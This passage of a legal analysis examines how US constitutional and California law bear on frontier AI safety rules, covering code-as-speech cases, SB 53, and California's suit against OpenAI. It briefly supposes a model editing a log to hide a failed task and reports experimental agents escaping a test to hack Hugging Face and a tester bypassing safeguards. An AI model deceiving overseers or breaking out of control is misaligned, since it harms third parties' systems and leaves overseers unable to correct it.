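| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Encryption source code | Source code is expressive as cryptographers use it, and requiring a licence to publish it was an unlawful prior restraint | The court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption source code | The First Amendment protects source code, and intermediate scrutiny applies | The court did not decide whether the licence rules were valid |
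| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Source and object code for unlocking DVDs | Code is protected when programmers use it to communicate with each other, but the government may ban it for what it does | Binds federal trial courts in New York |
| *Defense Distributed* (Third Circuit, 2026) | Files for 3D-printing guns | The First Amendment covers code only when the particular use expresses or communicates ideas | The company has petitioned the Supreme Court |

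Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files did or what ideas they conveyed, and it turned down a chance to add those details. The court said judges should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) points out that the ruling could help technology companies, because the court accepted that some code is protected.

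The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered "without more". A ruling on that question would probably affect AI models too. For now, California has no binding appellate precedent on code, because *Bernstein* was withdrawn, and Illinois is in a circuit that decided none of the four cases.

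### Are model weights and outputs speech?

People created the disputed files in all four cases, whereas a training process computes model weights. Lawfare concludes that weights almost never express anything a human meant to say. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) contrasts weights with source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to each other.

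A developer could answer that *Corley* protected object code, which is also hard to read, and that researchers learn a lot by examining weights. But people can learn from studying almost any object, and that doesn't make the object speech. The Third Circuit's approach suggests that whether weights count as speech depends on how they are used. A company that loads weights onto its own servers is communicating only with a machine, while a research group that publishes weights so others can check its findings has a better claim to be speaking.

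Outputs look much more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. Salib (2024) argues that an AI's output is not a communication from any protected speaker, and would give it only the weaker protection that courts give to listening and to tools such as loudspeakers. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further, arguing in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models have no intentions, so their outputs aren't speech and users have no First Amendment right to receive them.

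In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) bases that protection on people's right to receive ideas, whatever their source, and on the editorial choices developers make when they select training data, set alignment objectives and design guardrails. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports the first argument. In that case, the Supreme Court relied on the rights of recipients to strike down a restriction on communist propaganda mailed from abroad. But people had written the propaganda, so the case doesn't settle whether the right extends to text that no human wrote.

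The argument about editorial choices relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court said that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts under their own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but in a separate opinion she asked whether any human would be making an expressive choice if a platform told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool decided what was hateful. No other justice joined her opinion, and the Court didn't answer her question.

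A developer that writes down how its model should behave, then trains the model accordingly, has a better argument under *Moody* than the platform Barrett imagined. But that argument would mostly protect the developer from rules about which opinions the model may express. It seems much weaker as a basis for a right to release a model that can break into a hospital's computers.

The best-known ruling on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in central Florida, said at that stage she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026,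 so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and it doesn't bind other judges.

### Dangerous capabilities and dangerous messages

A government can still win if a court finds that a model is partly speech. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, because the government needed the cards to run the draft. Under the *O'Brien* test, a rule that burdens speech only incidentally must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict speech much more than that interest requires. It doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

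The Supreme Court applied similar scrutiny in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it shut out of the US market, where it had about 170 million users. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and upheld it unanimously because Congress wanted to stop a foreign adversary from collecting Americans' data. They gave substantial weight to the government's predictions of future danger. That deference would help a government defend a frontier safety law, which also rests on predictions, but it would help Congress more than California because the case involved national security and a foreign adversary, and the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

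Neither case helps much if the rule is about a model's message. Suppose one law bans the release of models that can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and another bans models that spread political misinformation. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the misinformation law, because it depends on what the model says. Most of the rules that Barthold, in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, expects to fail also depend on what the model says, including broad bans on AI-provided expert advice. Under Lawfare's analysis, the virus law would be a restriction on what a model does, like the DVD law in *Corley*.

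That distinction is less clear than Lawfare suggests. A chatbot helps someone make a virus by giving instructions, so an evaluator has to read its answers to judge how capable it is. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the federal government argued that a ban on helping terrorist groups regulated conduct. The Supreme Court replied that the plaintiffs, who wanted to teach such groups about international law, would violate the ban by speaking. The Court applied a more demanding test than *O'Brien* and still upheld the ban. Developers can therefore cite the decision to argue for the stricter test, and governments can cite it to argue that a rule can survive that test. A rule about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by itself would mostly avoid this problem, because breaking into a computer is conduct.

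### Official permission before release

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because such orders stop speech before the public can hear it. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But courts may treat dangerous technical information differently. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

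Licensing rules can also survive if they include the right procedures. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that such a board must decide quickly, go to court itself if it wants to stop a film, and prove its case there. The requirements are lighter when a permit does not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large park events, the Court required only adequate standards and access to judicial review.

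A rule requiring official approval before a model's release, like the one in the proposed federal MONITOR Act, would probably need to meet only the lighter requirements if a court accepted that dangerous capability isn't content. A legislature can't count on that, so it seems sensible to follow *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), which says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends including First Amendment protections in any licensing system anyway. The agency could publish its tests in advance, decide by a fixed deadline and give reasons that a court can review quickly. The deadline would be hard to set because a thorough evaluation of a frontier model can take weeks, compared with an afternoon for a film board to watch a film, and no precedent establishes how long a developer must wait.

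No state requires approval of a model's safety. New York and Illinois will require a disclosure statement before training or release, and that requirement should survive a challenge if the state has to accept any complete statement. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), however, the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks. A developer could cite that case if New York's office kept demanding more information and the developer couldn't train or release anything until the office was satisfied.

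### The order against Anthropic

The federal government has already forced a developer to withdraw frontier models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably identify users' nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. The administration said that a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

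The order looks weak under the licensing cases. Commerce relied on export controls and imposed the restriction by letter, without publishing a standard that Anthropic could meet. The dispute about the evidence also matters under *O'Brien*, because withdrawing one model does little good if people can get the same help from another. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a separate doubt about whether the department had authority to issue the order, since someone who sends a prompt to Fable never receives its weights or code.

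No court decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose Canadian developers lost access, sued on 23 June, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It argued, among other things, that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some emergency controls to protect the free flow of ideas. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, and Legion dropped its suit (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Similarly, in *Bernstein*, the government relaxed its encryption rules before the Ninth Circuit finished rehearing the case, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

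A government request can also be a prior restraint if officials back it with threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the administration's approach a de facto licensing regime, although an executive order issued that month disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A developer would need evidence of coercion to show that such a request was a prior restraint. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the administration's framework for reviewing models was still secret in September, when the advocacy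 group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

A developer could also claim that officials were punishing it for its opinions. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* describes a 2026 ruling that the government violated Anthropic's free speech rights by labelling it a supply chain risk. The company had spoken publicly about AI policy and refused to allow certain military uses of its models. The ruling was about Anthropic's own speech and doesn't establish that Claude's output is protected, but a developer could cite it to challenge a release ban that seemed to target a critic.

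### Security, shutdown, testing and training

A duty to protect model weights from theft is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't stop a developer from saying anything. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration soon rescinded. The rule set strict standards for some foreign data centres that stored powerful models' weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists its requirements for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains. Rules about staff need the most care. Rozenshtein points out that export controls on weights could shut out Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A state that excluded foreign employees would face a serious equal protection challenge.

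A requirement that developers be able to shut down their models should also survive, as long as it covers only copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did. The developer can keep offering the model and decides when to shut it down. Letting officials order a shutdown raises a more serious free speech problem, because they can cut off millions of people from a tool for writing and finding information. A legislature could limit that power to emergencies and require a prompt hearing afterwards.

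Delaying release until a model passes safety tests is harder to defend, but a state could do it by specifying the tests and letting the developer release the model as soon as it passes. In Lawfare's example, experts try to make a model design a new bioweapon, and if they succeed, the developer has to add effective safeguards or shelve the model. Lawfare compares this to a ban on fires during a dry year, which also stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison works if a developer can realistically pass. Lawfare accepts that a state could not deliberately set an impossible standard, and a test that failed a model after a single successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safeguards) might be nearly impossible to pass.

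Training is the regulated activity least like ordinary speech, because calculations on a company's own servers don't communicate anything to anyone. But the First Amendment also protects some of the steps needed to produce speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois held that the First Amendment protects making an audio recording as well as publishing it. A developer could argue that training a model is a comparable step.

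Even if a court agreed, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a cap on computing power, because the cap would apply regardless of what the model might output. A ban on training with particular political material would be much harder to defend. The main problem with a general cap is that it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones, and nobody can test a model before it exists. The government would have to explain why it couldn't wait and restrict release instead. It could point to dangers that arise before release, such as theft or a model escaping its developer's control, but it would need evidence that larger training runs make those dangers more likely. The groups that sued five AI companies in November to halt further development may have to answer the same question.

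### Publishing model weights

Open-weight release gives developers their best free speech argument, because publishing weights looks a lot like publishing code. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict it. A volunteer who posts weights with an explanation of how to study and modify them resembles the professor in *Junger* more than a company that sells access through its own servers does. A law could also ban open release without mentioning it, by requiring safeguards that users can't remove. Nobody could publish a dangerous model's weights and comply, because users can retrain their own copies. The government's best answer is that publication can't be undone, so a developer that discovers a danger afterwards can't withdraw the model. *Corley* also helps the government, because the Second Circuit let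 it stop people from posting the DVD code despite the code's expressive value. A court could therefore uphold a ban on publishing weights that give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, if the government had test results to prove it. A ban on all open-weight models above a compute threshold would be much harder to justify, especially if people could already download equally capable models from abroad.

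## Are the duties clear enough to enforce, and how could an accused developer defend itself?

Most of the duties are clear enough to survive a facial challenge for vagueness, because they carry civil penalties and apply to companies whose lawyers can study the text. A developer would have a better chance arguing that the law is vague as applied to the specific conduct a state seeks to penalise, or that it doesn't cover the model in question. The second defence has become more important because some of the most capable models now fall below the compute threshold. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on older, much broader laws that have no threshold, so OpenAI will need other defences.

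### How clear a business rule has to be

Under the Constitution's Due Process Clause, a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this rule less strictly to businesses. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an Illinois village's ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that businesses can read the relevant law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. It added that an unclear law does less harm when the penalty is civil.

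The same decision also helps developers, because the Court said a law must be clearer if it might discourage protected speech. A vagueness claim against a duty to publish therefore has a better chance than one against a duty to secure model weights. Developers could also cite Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), which questioned why civil laws should get more leeway when many civil penalties are harsher than criminal ones. But he wrote only for himself, and courts still give civil laws more leeway.

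### xAI's vagueness claim

In March 2026, Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013, including on xAI's claim that the law is too vague. The ruling is preliminary, so xAI can still pursue the claim.

xAI's best target is the undefined phrase "high-level summary". A developer might reasonably wonder whether "public web data" is enough to identify a source or whether it must name websites. But the twelve listed items narrow the phrase considerably, and xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all posted something. xAI can reply that the attorney general had issued no guidance when it sued, and that the law must meet the stricter version of the test because it compels speech.

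California weakened the claim by telling the court that the law requires only general descriptions. If the attorney general later penalised a developer for giving too little detail, the developer could quote that statement and argue that it had no fair notice of a stricter reading. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *FCC v. Fox* (2012), when it set aside the FCC's findings against broadcasters because the agency had changed its policy on brief swearing and nudity after the programmes aired. xAI's argument would therefore be more useful against a penalty than it has been against the law as a whole.

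### Catastrophic risk

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets thresholds for casualties and damage but not for probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", a standard that might lead one developer to ignore a remote danger that another would analyse at length.

Courts rarely find words like these too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a criminal sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, mainly because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime. The Court did not doubt that laws applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct are constitutional. A developer assessing its own model is much closer to applying a standard to real conduct than to imagining a typical crime.

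The definition also contains exclusions that could help an accused developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. A company accused of understating a weapons risk could try to show that its model only repeated information from a textbook. The state might answer that the model combined scattered steps into a usable plan that no textbook contained. The dispute would then be more about evidence than about whether the law is clear.

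Uncertainty about the definition of "catastrophic risk" is also a limited problem, because the definition mostly determines what a developer's documents must cover, and a cautious company can cover more. SB 53 doesn't punish a company for creating such a risk.

### Critical safety incidents

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, so a developer should usually recognise one afterwards.

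The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, is the least clear part of the law. Suppose a model edits a log during routine testing to hide that it failed a task. The developer has to decide whether the model used "deceptive techniques" to get around its controls, and whether the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Competent engineers could disagree, especially about the risk.

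It is also unclear when California's 15-day reporting period begins. It runs from "discovering" the incident, which could mean the day an engineer saw the altered log or the day the company concluded that the episode qualified. New York and Illinois handle this better, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the period. SB 53 lets a company file a short report and amend it later, which makes early reporting less risky. A court would probably uphold the provision, but might refuse to penalise a developer that had made a reasonable decision and recorded its reasons.

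### A developer's own framework

A developer can hardly claim that it had no notice of a safety framework it wrote, but it can dispute what the framework means. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early dispute of this kind. In February 2026, a watchdog group said that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a new model, and OpenAI denied it. The attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty over the release.

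If such a dispute reached court, the judge would have to decide who benefits from unclear wording. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state if the developer wrote the disputed text. But courts also want people to have fair warning before they pay a penalty. That argument would help the developer, and it would carry some weight because each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A judge would probably accept a reasonable interpretation that the company had applied consistently, and would be more suspicious of one that first appeared after the release.

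The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk raises fewer concerns about fair notice because it exempts statements made in good faith. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court said that requiring knowledge or intent can partly offset a law's vagueness. The duties to follow a framework and report incidents have no good-faith exemption.

### Models below the compute threshold

A developer can avoid many of these questions if training its model took 10²⁶ operations or fewer. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing than that to train.

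SB 53 can still cover Anthropic if its later models are smaller, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer and nothing in the definition removes that status. But most of the duties concern only frontier models. The framework has to cover only those models, and a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It must report incidents only if they involve frontier models, though SB 53 encourages reports about incidents with other models.

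If Kaplan's figures follow the statute's method of counting, Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to publish transparency reports for most of its 2026 releases. The count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't avoid the duty by dividing the training into stages. The examples below apply the definitions to invented figures.

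| Situation | Is the model a frontier model? | Is the company a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A base model takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes, at 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The company makes another version of the same base model with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations of extra training | No, at 9.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes, because of the first version |
| A company starts a training run that it plans to take to 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Arguably not until the run passes 10²⁶ | Yes, from the start |
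| A start-up uses 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune another company's model, which took 3 × 10²⁶ | Probably | Probably not, because the start-up itself used too little computing |

The law is less clear about a small model trained on the answers of a much larger one. SB 53 doesn't mention the computing used to produce those answers. The state could argue that this computing was part of the small model's training, but the developer seems to have the better interpretation, because the rule for counting computing mentions only training runs and modifications to an earlier model. The larger model might still be a frontier model itself, in which case the company's framework would have to cover it even if only employees used it.

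In a penalty case, the state would normally have to prove that the model exceeded the threshold, using records that the developer holds. Public estimates would be weak evidence, since Kaplan wrote that they have typically overstated the computing used for Claude models. California's legislature anticipated some of these problems. According to the text archived by AGORA, when the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this.

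A threshold based on capabilities would cover efficient but dangerous models, though it would be harder to apply before training and easier to challenge as vague. New York and Illinois use the same numerical threshold as California, so developers have the same defence there.

### *California v. OpenAI*

California's unfair competition law applies to all businesses, however much computing they use. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under that law in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit followed the July incident in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

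Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes him complaining that OpenAI sent "just a smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is the company's own count, and not all of the events were confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

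The state makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** The law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests, failed to follow its own policies, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is a harmful condition that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta says that unsafe training and testing endanger anyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this danger outweighs any social value of testing in that way.

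He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

How much OpenAI might pay depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a count of many individual communications. An order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost the company more than any penalty.

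OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

### Why the state didn't sue under SB 53

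The caption and opening paragraphs of the California Attorney General's complaint do not mention SB 53, and press accounts describe no claim under it.

The likely reason is that SB 53 didn't cover what happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the July incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Nobody appears to have died, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. The state might have invoked the category for deceptive models, but it would have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It might also have had to prove that experimental models had already passed the compute threshold. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

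SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim. Unfair competition law treats a violation of almost any other statute as an "unlawful" practice, so the state could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 by departing from its published framework. The allegation that OpenAI ignored its internal policies suggests the state may make this argument. But the state doesn't need SB 53 to argue that OpenAI misled people or acted unfairly.

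### How OpenAI could defend itself

OpenAI's public statement doesn't set out a legal defence. The arguments below and the state's replies are inferences from California law and similar cases.

OpenAI could first argue that it had no fair notice. No statute specified how to isolate an experimental model, and "unfair" is far less precise than anything in SB 53. The state could rely on *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which a hotel company whose network had been hacked three times argued that the Federal Trade Commission had never explained what data security it required. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the company needed only fair notice that its conduct could violate the general ban on unfair practices, and that the repeated break-ins should have alerted it. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If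 the state can prove that, the comparison is a good one, though the decision would not bind a California court.

Fair notice would be a weaker defence to the claim about misleading statements, because companies already know they may not deceive customers. OpenAI might argue that its safety statements were part of a public debate and not commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Nike's statements on working conditions in its factories. It reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. OpenAI could still defend statements that were true, or too general to mislead anyone.

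The argument that other labs have had similar problems is a weak legal defence, because a prosecutor or attorney general doesn't have to pursue every offender at once. It could still help OpenAI show that its precautions met industry standards at the time.

The nuisance claim is more open to attack. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of a legal product. California courts have been more receptive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The Oklahoma court objected in part that a manufacturer doesn't control a product after selling it, but that doesn't help OpenAI much because it was running the agents itself.

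OpenAI could more plausibly argue that the July attack is over and that it harmed a few identifiable organisations, not the public at large. The state would answer that it wants to end unsafe testing, which has continued to threaten other people's systems. The 80 losses of control would be important evidence, and the court would need to know how many affected anyone outside OpenAI. The state can now seek those details through the lawsuit as well as by subpoena, subject to Fourth Amendment limits on such demands.

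OpenAI could argue that SB 53 displaces the general statutes, and that a judge should not impose rules that lawmakers left out. California's legislature considered frontier AI in detail, chose to require transparency and set no standards for testing. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. OpenAI would cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court said that plaintiffs can't use the unfair competition law against conduct that the legislature has permitted.

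*Cel-Tech* probably helps the state more, because the court distinguished between making conduct lawful and merely not making it unlawful. SB 53 doesn't authorise anyone to run unsafe tests. The legislature expressly displaced local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so it knew how to displace other law when it wanted to. It also found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Remedies under the unfair competition law are additional to those in other statutes unless a law expressly says otherwise. A court would therefore probably let the case continue, though it might hesitate to order OpenAI to follow detailed safety rules that the legislature had declined to adopt.

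A developer could raise vagueness again when the court decides what to order, because a company has to be able to tell what a court order requires. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court in Atlanta set aside an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because it didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. An order that OpenAI test its models "safely" would have the same defect. An order to keep certain experimental agents off the public internet and monitor them continuously would be much easier to enforce.

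Other states have asked for even less precise orders. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A judge would have to decide what those values are and what evidence would be enough. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which is clearer but leaves open who would oversee the company and by what standard.

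### The advocacy groups' suit

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in the same court on 12 November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to the Associated Press, and they also rely on unfair competition and public nuisance law. Their main obstacle is standing. State courts don't have to follow the federal standing rules, but since 2004 a private plaintiff has needed to lose money or property to sue under California's unfair competition law. For a public nuisance claim, a private plaintiff must show a special injury. The groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with harms from AI, according to the National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. That could give them standing for the unfair competition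 claim. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can have standing if it spends staff time countering an unfair practice, as long as the work wasn't preparation for a lawsuit. But time spent responding to existing harms is a weak basis for an order against every future model, and the groups haven't yet lost anything from a possible catastrophe. A headline in the legal news service Law360, *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, reports similar doubts among lawyers about suing before a disaster happens. The attorney general doesn't have to show a loss of his own, so his suit is more likely to produce a ruling on whether these old laws apply to unsafe training and testing.

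## Can a state regulate a model built elsewhere, and can the White House stop it?

New York can probably regulate a model trained in Texas if the developer offers it to New Yorkers, and the President can't cancel New York's law by executive order. The Constitution limits how far one state's rules can reach into other states, but the Supreme Court loosened those limits in 2023. Displacing a valid state law requires a federal law, and Congress has not passed one on frontier AI.

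The Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, limits a state's reach. Courts infer from it that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has not acted, an implied limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law can violate this limit by discriminating against outsiders, regulating conduct wholly outside the state, or burdening interstate trade far more than it benefits the state.

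### Discrimination against outsiders

Courts nearly always strike down laws that favour local businesses over competitors from other states. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York laws that let in-state wineries ship directly to customers but made this difficult or impossible for out-of-state wineries. None of the three frontier safety laws treats a developer differently because of where it is based.

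A developer could still argue that New York and Illinois have put costs almost entirely on companies from California. That argument failed in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running petrol stations, and the whole burden fell on outsiders because no oil producers were based in the state. The Court upheld the law because it gave local companies no advantage over outsiders in the same position, and because the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market rather than particular firms.

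The $500 million revenue threshold is slightly easier to challenge. In *Family Winemakers v. Jenkins* (2010), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts rule that restricted only wineries above a certain size, because every winery in Massachusetts was below it. But there was also evidence that legislators had wanted to help local wineries. It would be hard to show that New York and Illinois chose their threshold to protect local start-ups, because California uses the same figure and several of the companies above it are based there.

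### Conduct in another state

The Supreme Court once seemed to have a broad rule against states controlling what happens in other states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), it struck down a Connecticut law that made brewers promise to charge no more there than in neighbouring states. The Court said a state may not control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders, even if the legislature did not intend to. Taken literally, this rule would threaten many laws, because a company that changes its product for a large state often changes it for everyone.

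The Supreme Court rejected the literal reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. The state raises few pigs, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere. All nine justices agreed that such out-of-state effects are not enough to make a law almost automatically invalid. The Court interpreted *Healy* and similar decisions as being about states protecting their own businesses or consumers at the expense of people in other states.

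Some of the old rule survives. The *Ross* opinion distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law that regulated transactions between people with no connection to the state. The law could block a corporate takeover even if no shareholders lived in Illinois. In 2025, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota relied on the same idea to block the state's limit on generic drug prices, because the limit could apply to a sale made outside Minnesota between a manufacturer and a wholesaler that were both based elsewhere.

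New York's law largely avoids this problem by covering only models that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York. A developer that objects can stay out of the state, although few would want to give up its market. SB 53 defines a frontier developer without reference to California. A company that trained a model in Texas, used it only there and sold nothing to Californians would have a good argument that California couldn't demand a summary of the model's risks. The leading developers all do business in California, so this company is mostly hypothetical. A judge could also protect it without striking down any of the law, because California courts presume that state statutes don't apply to conduct elsewhere unless the legislature says so.

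Illinois faces a more specific difficulty, which is a precedent from the federal appeals court that covers both Illinois and Indiana. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the court struck down Indiana rules on how out-of-state manufacturers of vaping liquid ran their factories. The rules prescribed the design of clean rooms, required constant video surveillance and made manufacturers hire a security firm that met unusual specifications. A developer in San Francisco could compare them to SB 315's yearly audit, for which it must open its offices and internal records to an outsider.

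*Legato* predates *Ross*, and a court might now decide it differently. The comparison is also imperfect, because the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed a framework it wrote itself, and Illinois doesn't tell the developer how to build its data centres. But *Legato* remains the best precedent in that circuit for challenging the audit, and it would be more useful if Illinois set its own technical standards for security or testing.

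### From *Pataki* to *Paxton*

Online businesses could once also argue that the internet has no state borders. *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997) concerned a New York law against sending sexual material to minors by computer. A federal trial judge blocked the law, partly because website owners had no practical way to keep New Yorkers out, so they had to follow New York's rules everywhere or risk prosecution.

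Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that technology has removed the factual basis for *Pataki*, because companies can now detect where users are, turn features on or off by state and check identities. The essay relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages and acknowledged how much the internet had changed since the 1990s.

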